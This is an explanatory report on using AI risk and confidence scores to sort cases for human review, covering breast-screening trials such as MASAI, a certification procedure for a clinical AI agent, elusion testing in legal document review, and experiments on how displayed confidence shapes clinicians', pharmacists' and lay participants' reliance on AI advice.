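A worklist changes the order in which radiologists read images without removing any from review, and the ordering worked as intended. Half of the critical X-rays had a finished report within 19 minutes of the start of the session, compared with 64 minutes for normal ones. Without the AI, waits did not differ significantly between categories. However, only 28 X-rays were critical, and waits for normal X-rays also fell by 90%, so much of the overall time saving came from something other than the order.

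Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of cases and added a finding of their own in 3%, and they treat both figures as signs of vigilance. The 47% figure suggests that radiologists were checking what the AI had flagged. The 3% figure is harder to interpret, because it would be low whether the AI missed very little or the radiologists noticed few of its misses. An abnormal X-ray that the AI classes as normal goes later in the queue and probably gets a shorter look.

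### Cancers in scans that nobody reads

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied the same arithmetic to 114,229 real mammograms from one US institution, 864 of them from women who were found to have breast cancer within a year. Radiologists had read every scan, so the researchers knew which cancers the radiologists had caught. They then simulated a rule under which an AI called Mirai would clear the lowest-risk scans and no radiologist would read them.

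| | Risk cutoff of 0.20 | Risk cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody would read | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among those scans | 223 | 49 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| False alarms avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

Mirai's ranking was useful, since leaving out 75% of the scans at random would have left about 645 cancers unread instead of 223. At the higher cutoff, 74% of the cancers would reach a radiologist, and radiologists had caught 90% of those. But by the formula, 289 of the 864 cancers would go undetected, compared with the 148 that radiologists missed when they read everything.

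Bernstein and colleagues argue that the real loss might be smaller, because radiologists may do better with fewer scans and a higher share of cancers among them. If radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining scans, the net loss would be 121 cancers rather than 141 at the higher cutoff, and zero at the lower one. The estimate that a program could drop 36% of its scans without missing more cancers is based on this assumption. But the researchers chose the 30% as an illustration and say the true rate is unknown. With no improvement, a program using the lower cutoff would miss 30 more cancers.

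Their argument also shows that the formula oversimplifies by treating the detection rate as fixed. Evans and colleagues found in everyday screening that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. A score that ranks well should therefore raise the detection rate among the cases sent to review and lower it among the accepted ones, so a glance at the accepted cases is likely to catch less as the score improves.

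### Certifying a cutoff before using it

A hospital can test a sorting rule on its own past cases before letting an AI's answers through unchecked. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a test for an AI agent that takes a patient's history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The agent used Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and questioned simulated patients built from real hospital records. In the main evaluation, which had 551 cases of seven common acute conditions, the agent was right 84% of the time.

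The researchers based their confidence score on the evidence alone. When the agent is ready to submit, the system hides the proposed diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. It then gives the same model only the history, examination findings, lab results and imaging, and has it rate whether they are sufficient to support a diagnosis, with five options from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system takes the model's probability for each option, corrects for the options the model favors when given a blank record, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1.

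When Qiu and colleagues accepted the half of the cases with the highest evidence scores, 98.91% of the accepted diagnoses were right. When they used token probability as the score instead, 89.82% were right. About three of the accepted diagnoses were wrong with the evidence score, compared with 28 with token probability. Agreement across five complete runs did as well as the evidence score but took about five times as much computing.

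They also asked the model directly for a probability between 0 and 1. More than 60% of the cases scored either 1.0 or 0.95, so a cutoff meant to accept half of the cases fell among cases with the same score. For a target of 98% accuracy, the share of cases the rule could accept varied from 40% to 60%, depending on how the tied cases happened to be ordered.

With the evidence score, the rule sent 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses to clinicians and let three through. If clinicians caught 80% of the 85, as in the invented example, they would miss 17. With a ranking this good, most of the remaining errors would be ones clinicians missed during review, which Qiu and colleagues did not test. They do warn that showing busy clinicians a set of diagnoses that are often wrong could lead to automation bias.

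The local certification step works as follows:

1. The hospital collects between 120 and 300 past cases with known diagnoses and decides in advance what share to accept, in this study half.
2. It ranks the cases by score and fixes the cutoff that accepts that share.
3. It counts how many accepted diagnoses were right and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the true rate.
4. If that estimate is at least 95%, the AI may accept cases above the cutoff. If not, the hospital repeats the test using agreement across five runs. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician.

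The cautious estimate in step 3 is the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval. With n accepted cases, a share p of them right, and z = 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence, it is

L = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a hospital tests 300 cases and accepts 150, the rule allows at most three errors among the 150. With four errors, 97.3% of the accepted diagnoses are right, but the lower estimate is 94.2% and the rule fails. With 60 accepted cases, the rule fails after a single error. The hospital also has to choose the share in step 1 before looking at the results. When the researchers searched the test cases for the cutoff that accepted the most, the rule met its target much less often on new cases.

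Qiu and colleagues simulated this procedure 200 times for each group of patients, each time certifying on some cases and checking the result on the rest. For the seven acute conditions, the evidence score passed in 98% of the simulations. For 599 patients with acute abdominal pain, it usually failed because 96.67% of accepted diagnoses were right, which was too close to the target for a sample of that size. Using agreement across five runs raised the share of correct diagnoses to 99%. In one case of gallbladder inflammation, the agent diagnosed a milder gallstone problem on its first run and got it right on the other four. The evidence was sufficient and the score was high, but the agent had misread the evidence on that first run. The score can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't take the diagnosis into account.

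Other groups had to go entirely to clinicians, for different reasons. On 274 cases from nine groups of specialties, the small model wasn't accurate enough. It was right in 48% of cases overall and 55% of the half the rule accepted. Repeated runs didn't help much, since the model often produced five different wrong diagnoses for the same patient. In a case of tuberculosis of the nervous system, three of the five runs obtained a positive test for tuberculosis and still diagnosed something else. The strongest replacement the researchers tried, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 86% in the accepted half. No model met the 95% target, even when the rule accepted only the top fifth of cases.

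In 181 patients with liver cancer, the agent had to distinguish a common type of tumor from a rarer one, and its accepted diagnoses were less accurate when evidence was missing. With complete records, 98.9% of them were right, although every accepted case was the common type, and a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports matched the agent's overall accuracy. The share of correct diagnoses fell to 94.5% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the reports, and to 84.6% without any imaging. In a larger group with more patients who had the rarer type, it was 88.3% even with complete records. Here the five runs tended to agree on the same wrong diagnosis, so checking whether they agreed did not catch these errors.

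This was all a simulation on past cases, and the researchers excluded 23 pancreatic cancers that were hard to diagnose without detailed imaging. The certificate also covers only patients like those in the sample, so it would not apply to a hospital's new mix of liver cancers if that mix changed after the test.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

The strongest evidence that sorting can work comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's national breast screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with the AI system Transpara. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so the AI could not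 clear a scan by itself.

The main question was how many interval cancers followed, meaning cancers that come to light after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The final report in *The Lancet*, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without.

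| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists did 44% less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) both presented the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse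 on this measure. For a program short of radiologists, this result is important even if the true reduction is zero.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. The calculation counts interval cancers as the ones screening missed. The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although random assignment should have made the groups about equal. AI-supported screening probably found most of the extra cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found. Some may have been harmless cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and finding these raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

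The score concentrated the detected cancers in a small share of the scans. In an interim analysis of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found the following:

| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
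| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

So the second reader's time went to the 7% of mammograms that contained 85% of the cancers found. That is close to the best case in the invented example, with the advantage that a radiologist still read every accepted case in full. The table counts only the cancers radiologists found, so it can't show how many they missed among the low-scoring mammograms.

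MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting, because the AI also did several other things. Radiologists could see every mammogram's score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after reading the image without them. For the riskiest 1%, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could have found the extra cancers because of the marks, because they took greater care with high-scoring images, or because sorting put two readers where they were most useful. To separate these effects, a trial would need additional groups, such as one with sorting but no marks and another with marks but two readers for everyone.

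Lång and colleagues combined them on purpose. They expected low scores to make radiologists raise fewer false alarms and high scores to make them miss fewer cancers, so they set out to use the bias that AI introduces instead of removing it. The false-alarm rate did not rise, which they took as a sign that the bias was not harmful. Radiologists also used their own judgment on the riskiest 1%, calling back only 39% of those women. But the false-alarm rate is weak evidence about missed cancers, and the researchers warn that overreliance could grow as people come to trust the system.

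Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is running the AI on the standard group's mammograms to compare low-scoring and high-scoring images across the two groups. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 had no marks, so comparing them should show what one reader who sees a low score misses relative to two readers who see no score.

### Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed

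A sorting score is most useful if it is high for the cancers that a radiologist would miss on a single reading. A score that is high for the cancers radiologists already find may not be high for these. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers caught at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers caught at screening but did no better on interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no score could have identified them.

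*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined missed cancers in a US hospital system where radiologists were already using an AI tool, Transpara. Each of 24,427 mammograms was read by one radiologist, who had Transpara's score and marks available. Screening missed 18 cancers that were diagnosed within the following year. Transpara had scored eight of the 18 as low risk, nine as intermediate and one as elevated. It had marked the cancer in three cases and a different part of the breast in another seven.

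About 5% of the cancers that radiologists caught had a low score, compared with 44% of the ones they missed. If the hospital had added a second reader for every mammogram with an intermediate or elevated score, that reader would have read 9,443 images to see ten of the missed cancers. A second reader for elevated scores alone would have read 922 images and seen one missed cancer.

This hospital did not use the scores to decide whose mammograms were read, so the study doesn't show that sorting caused any of the misses. Low scores may have reassured the radiologists, or the cancers may have been hard for anyone to see. Half of them turned up on MRI scans of high-risk women, and MRI can show tumors that a mammogram does not. Eighteen cases is also a very small sample. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who plans to use the AI's score to find cancers that both the radiologist and the AI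 missed.

Ambinder and colleagues also found that scores would draw too much attention to women with scars or the small metal clips left by earlier biopsies, which the AI can mistake for signs of cancer. Elevated scores were about twice as common in these women as in others, although cancer was about equally common in both groups. About 5% of their elevated scores correctly indicated cancer, compared with 14% for other women. A program that can do only a fixed number of reviews would therefore use more of them on old scars and clips.

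### Document review in lawsuits

Lawyers have sorted documents by AI score for longer than most hospitals have sorted scans that way. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have to search millions of emails and files. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The lawyers then read down the list to a cutoff and usually leave everything below it unread. A federal judge in New York approved the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*.

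The usual measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity. Nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so lawyers estimate how many are left in the discarded pile by reading a random sample of it. This is the elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

Suppose a company collects 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the 30,000 with the highest scores, find 9,000 relevant ones and propose to discard the other 70,000. They draw 1,500 documents at random from the discarded pile and find that 15 are relevant. The elusion rate is 1%, so the pile probably contains about 700 relevant documents, and the estimated recall is 9,000 / 9,700, or 93%. Because of sampling error, the pile could plausibly contain anywhere from 390 to 1,150 relevant documents, which puts recall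 between 89% and 96%. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the pile could still have held about 140.

A low elusion rate doesn't prove that recall is high. If the lawyers had found only 300 relevant documents in the part they read, the same 1% would mean they had found 300 out of 1,000, a recall of 30%. Low prevalence causes this problem, as it does in breast screening. When relevant documents are rare, almost any large set of discarded documents will have a low elusion rate.

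The estimate also assumes that the lawyers recognize relevant documents when they read them. If they recognize only 80% of the relevant documents, both in the main review and in the sample, the true recall in the example is about 74% instead of 93%. A 2018 court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case in Chicago, addressed this by requiring a test of the reviewers as well as the software. The sample would include 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked not relevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert was to judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

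Sampling the discarded pile is easier in law than in medicine. A lawyer who reads a sampled email can usually decide on the spot whether it is relevant, while a second radiologist may miss the same faint tumor as the first, and it may take two years to find out that the patient had cancer. A weakness of the test in litigation is that it counts every document equally. A review with 93% recall may still miss the one email that would have decided the case, and a sample of 1,500 documents out of 70,000 has about a 2% chance of including it.

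Newer review tools use language models, which can score each document against a written description of what is relevant without first learning from thousands of labels. The elusion test still works for these tools because it checks the discarded pile, however the software made it. Their scores may be harder to use, because if a model gives most documents one of a few round numbers, as the medical models did, a small change in the cutoff could move tens of thousands of documents at once. Lawyers can also rewrite the description quickly after a disappointing test, and doing so is often sensible. But they then need a fresh random sample, because a description rewritten to catch the 15 missed documents will do well on those 15 even if it doesn't find the rest.

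## How a displayed confidence level changes the reader's scrutiny

A displayed confidence score can influence how closely a professional examines each case, even when no sorting rule decides which cases they see. A radiologist might study a scan for minutes when the AI's confidence is 60% and for seconds when it is 97%. Nobody has set a cutoff for this, and the radiologist may not notice that their attention varies.

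### How a score shifts attention

Readers take a displayed confidence score as a sign of accuracy. They spend less effort on high-confidence output, where a mistake seems unlikely, and look harder at low-confidence output, which they are also quicker to reject. This works if answers with lower scores are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a lawyer reviews a batch of AI answers containing 20 errors. The lawyer catches 80% of errors with a careful reading, 40% with a quick one, and 60%, or 12 errors, by giving every answer equal attention. If the lawyer instead reads low-confidence answers carefully and the rest quickly, they catch 14 errors when 15 of the 20 are in low-confidence answers, but only 10 when 15 are in high-confidence answers.

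People tend to take an AI's displayed confidence level at face value. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the city in a photograph, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | Overreliance rate | Rate of rejecting good advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
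|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Displaying a confidence level ten points too high or too low reduced the benefit of the advice by about 40%. An error of that size is realistic, since the 11 language models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

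A displayed confidence level may not be the probability that the AI is correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports an experiment in which school students judged knee X-rays. The displayed confidence was based on how far the AI's probability was from 50%, rescaled so that a probability of 75% appeared as a confidence of 50%.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. High AI confidence scores raised trust and led to overreliance, which lowered diagnostic accuracy. With low scores, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer to decide. These are the expected effects, but the images with low scores may also have been harder for people,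 which would lengthen their decisions regardless of the score displayed.

Displaying an AI's confidence can speed up or slow down review, and faster review is a benefit only if the reviewer still catches the errors. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on MRI scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds and their trust in the outlines rose. By contrast, people checking facts in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tended to take longer when they could see the AI's confidence.

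An AI's confidence can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was not. The difference is small, but people who feel sure of a decision have less reason to check it.

### A test with logic puzzles

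In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is high on wrong answers and low on right ones. They recruited 184 members of the public to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle alone, saw an AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

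On eight puzzles, the displayed confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven other puzzles, the researchers reversed this pattern, and accuracy rose by only two points, which could be chance. The remaining five puzzles showed medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the reversed pattern miscalibrated, but it is worse than ordinary overconfidence because it ranks errors as safe, as in the worst case of the sorting example.

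The researchers also calculated two indexes of how people responded to advice. The automation bias index compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The conservatism index compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they switched. A value above 1 on either index means the harmful response was more common.

| AI's stated confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism |
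|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

In this study, the AI's low-confidence displays did more harm than its high-confidence ones. Participants usually kept their own right answers even when the AI was confidently wrong, but they also mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right with low confidence. If a hospital lowered all its AI's confidence scores as a precaution, clinicians could reject much of the AI's correct advice.

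Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants could partly sense when the AI's stated confidence did not fit its advice, because they rated the advice slightly more useful when the two fit (2.21 against 2.09 out of 4). This evidence is thin, and the level of confidence made a much larger difference to the ratings (2.48 for high, 1.87 for low). People seem to have valued the AI's certainty more than its accuracy.

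The experiment shows that a misleading confidence score can cancel nearly all the benefit of advice, but not how large the effect would be in a hospital or law firm. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles without help, barely more than the 20% they would get by guessing. Someone who cannot solve a puzzle has little besides the confidence score to judge the advice by, while a radiologist can examine the scan and a lawyer can read the case. The experiment's AI was also wrong half the time, which makes it much less accurate than most tools in professional use. Each puzzle always came with the same advice and confidence score, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the 18-point gap.

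### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested an uncertainty display with 30 US pharmacists. The task was a version of their normal work. Before a prescription goes out, a pharmacist compares the pills in the bottle with a reference image and accepts or rejects them. Each pharmacist in the trial did this on a screen for 100 prescriptions with AI and 100 without.

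Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's result for whether the pills matched on four features, such as color and shape. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the AI. A single green peak meant high confidence, and a flat spread of colors meant low confidence. The researchers included many of the AI's real mistakes, so its advice was right for 82 of the 100 prescriptions. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

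| Pills in the bottle | AI's advice | Prescriptions | No AI | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

A difference of two correct decisions can't support Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the histogram protected pharmacists against advice to accept the wrong pills. Only two prescriptions tested this, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 relevant decisions. The group with the histogram got 25 right, and the group without it got 23.

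There is better evidence that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious. They accepted about 5% of all prescriptions with the wrong pills when shown the histogram, 9% with advice only and 19% without AI. They also rejected more of the correct prescriptions, about 7.5% with the histogram compared with 4.6% with advice only. Most of these needless rejections went against correct AI advice to accept. Overall accuracy was 93.1% with the histogram and 94.2% with advice only, but a pharmacy could reasonably prefer the histogram because a needless second check does less harm than the wrong drug.

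Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tracked the pharmacists' eye movements in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*. Pharmacists with the histogram looked at the photo of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds for those with advice only, but still reached their decisions sooner. Without AI, pharmacists looked last at the bottle photo in two thirds of the checks. With the histogram, they looked last at the photo in a quarter of the checks and at the histogram in half.

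Pharmacists looked at the bottle photo for longer when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). They may have noticed a problem and checked again, but the pills the AI got wrong may also have been harder for pharmacists to identify.

Each group had 15 pharmacists, and those who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average, so differences between the pharmacists could account for some of the differences in results. Wrong pills made up 24% of the prescriptions in the trial, far more than in a real pharmacy. A review that Lester and colleagues cite found dispensing errors in about 1.5% of prescriptions. Pharmacists who rarely meet an error may look less carefully, as the radiologists did in everyday screening. The histogram showed the AI's actual uncertainty, so the trial did not test a misleading display.

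### Learning to correct a misleading score

A professional who uses the same tool every day might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it displays 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether experience can teach people to make this correction. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched colored dots for one second and saw which color the AI thought had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out the answer. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

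The study divided 200 participants into four groups, and the AI was right half the time in each. Its confidence scores were fairly accurate in one group, too high in another, too low in a third, and reversed in the fourth, where it showed higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

| Confidence pattern | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
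| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use the standard ones. The reversed pattern was much harder, and 44% of that group failed to learn it, meaning they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence c into v, the probability that the person thinks the AI is right:

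log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

In the group whose scores were too high, participants' general trust in the AI fell, but they gave more weight to its confidence. By the model's estimates, they began by treating a confidence of 60% as about a 70% chance that the AI was right and ended by treating it as about a 32% chance. To use the reversed scores, a person has to trust the AI less when its confidence is higher. Those who failed to learn this ended up giving the score almost no weight. Ignoring a misleading score isn't a bad result, but it gives up the information that a reversed score contains.

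After each round, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to their prediction error, g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They can't make this adjustment without knowing whether the AI was right. A radiologist may find out only much later, and a lawyer who leaves out a relevant case may never find out. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that late or missing feedback would probably make learning harder.

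Professionals would also see the AI's mistakes less often. Participants in the dot experiment saw about 25 mistakes in 50 rounds, while a doctor whose AI is wrong in 2% of cases would need 1,250 cases to see as many. The doctor may also have to learn a different pattern for each group of patients, as the brain scan study suggests. But a doctor can often judge the AI's answer from the scan itself, which the participants could not do.

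An organization could warn staff that a score is misleading. Li and colleagues tested such a warning in a second experiment with another 126 people. Before starting, participants learned whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they received feedback on ten practice photographs. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. Their overreliance rate was 32%, compared with 41% in the first experiment, but their rate of rejecting good advice was 80%, compared with 73%. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point gain in the first experiment. The warning lowered their trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

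### When the AI withholds its answer

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, proposes showing clinicians an AI's recommendation only when its confidence is above a threshold. Researchers usually test this kind of abstention by simulation, combining clinicians' unaided results for the cases where the AI abstains with results for the cases where it answers. The simulation assumes that a clinician who knows the AI has withheld its answer will decide as if there were no AI.

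*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. The study used cases from real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. It can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment. The AI gave each condition a separate score from 0 to 100.

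Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the software hid the predictions that were likely to do harm and displayed a message saying that the model "defers to you". They could still see its other predictions for the same patient. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that a hidden prediction could have gone either way and that they should make their own assessment.

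The main results concern the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the AI got mostly wrong.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the unaided baseline, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments without AI, so a simulation would have predicted the same rate when the AI abstained. They actually missed 42%, or 11 more for every 100 patients who needed the treatment. The formula for escaped errors has the same weakness if a hospital uses a detection rate measured without AI.

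Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or availability bias may have played a role: the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily, so the hidden ones seemed less likely.

The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a version that hid all three predictions for a patient could help. If missed treatments returned to normal, availability bias would be the better explanation, since no prediction would stand out. An earlier experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, on a wildlife conservation task, withheld the AI's whole output and found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice. The task and participants were too different for that result to settle the question.

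The evidence of harm is weaker for diagnosis, which the researchers had registered in advance as the main outcome. Clinicians' diagnoses were correct 63% of the time without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% when the software withheld them. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions after an abstention and 39% without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Treatment accuracy was also not significantly lower after an abstention than without AI. But missed treatments did increase significantly, which matters because delaying antibiotics can be dangerous in this illness.

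Abstention still gave the best results overall. On the 107 predictions that the AI got mostly right, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% in the abstention group. Combining these figures with those for the wrong predictions gives a rough overall accuracy of 73%, 75% and 77%. But the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A hospital would have to rely on something like the AI's own confidence, which would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

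Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% after an abstention among the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before, and from 30% to 43% among the 181 who had not. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The survey question asked about "a clinical decision support tool", which could include simple alerts that don't use AI.

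## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Clinicians who see wrong advice can still reject it. In the sorting example, reviewers were assumed to catch 80% of the AI errors shown to them. Most experiments with clinicians have found lower detection rates, from about a fifth to about two thirds. The results depend on the task, the clinicians' experience and what the researchers compared.

### How researchers measure error detection

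The most informative measure compares clinicians' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong with their accuracy on the same cases without AI. If radiologists find 70% of a group of cancers on their own, but only 40% after an AI has cleared the scans, the 30-point drop is harm from the AI. They would have missed 30% of the cancers even without it.

Researchers can also have a clinician answer, see the AI's advice and answer again, then count how often wrong advice overturned a right first answer. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor is right at first in 80 of those 100 but switches to a wrong answer in 20 of the 80. Those 20 cases are 2% of all cases, 20% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and 25% of the cases where the AI was wrong and the doctor was right at first.

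Some experiments compare clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, but don't measure their accuracy without the AI. The difference combines the loss of correct advice with any harm from wrong advice. For example, a beginner who gets 40% of cases right alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice shows a 40-point drop, even though the wrong advice left them no less accurate than they were alone.

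An AI can raise a clinician's average accuracy while lowering it on the cases the AI gets wrong. In a made-up example, the AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases.

| Clinician's right answers | AI right (850 cases) | AI wrong (150 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 680 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| With AI | 782 (92%) | 75 (50%) | 857 (86%) |

The clinician gains 102 right answers where the AI is right and loses 45 where it is wrong. The average improves as long as the AI's accuracy is above

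loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the rise in the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right (12 points here) and the loss is the fall when it is wrong (30 points). The AI in the example therefore has to be right more than 71% of the time. An average also treats all mistakes as equal. If the 45 lost answers are missed cancers and the 102 gained ones are avoided false alarms, patients may be worse off.

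Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found this pattern among 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant was assigned three X-ray examinations from a pool of 21, all of the arm or hand. They judged the images first without AI, then with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's verdict and percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

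| Participants' accuracy | Images alone | After the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |

Without AI, the participants did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on the ones it got right, so they were well placed to correct its errors. But its verdicts seem to have made them do worse. In one examination, the AI missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence.

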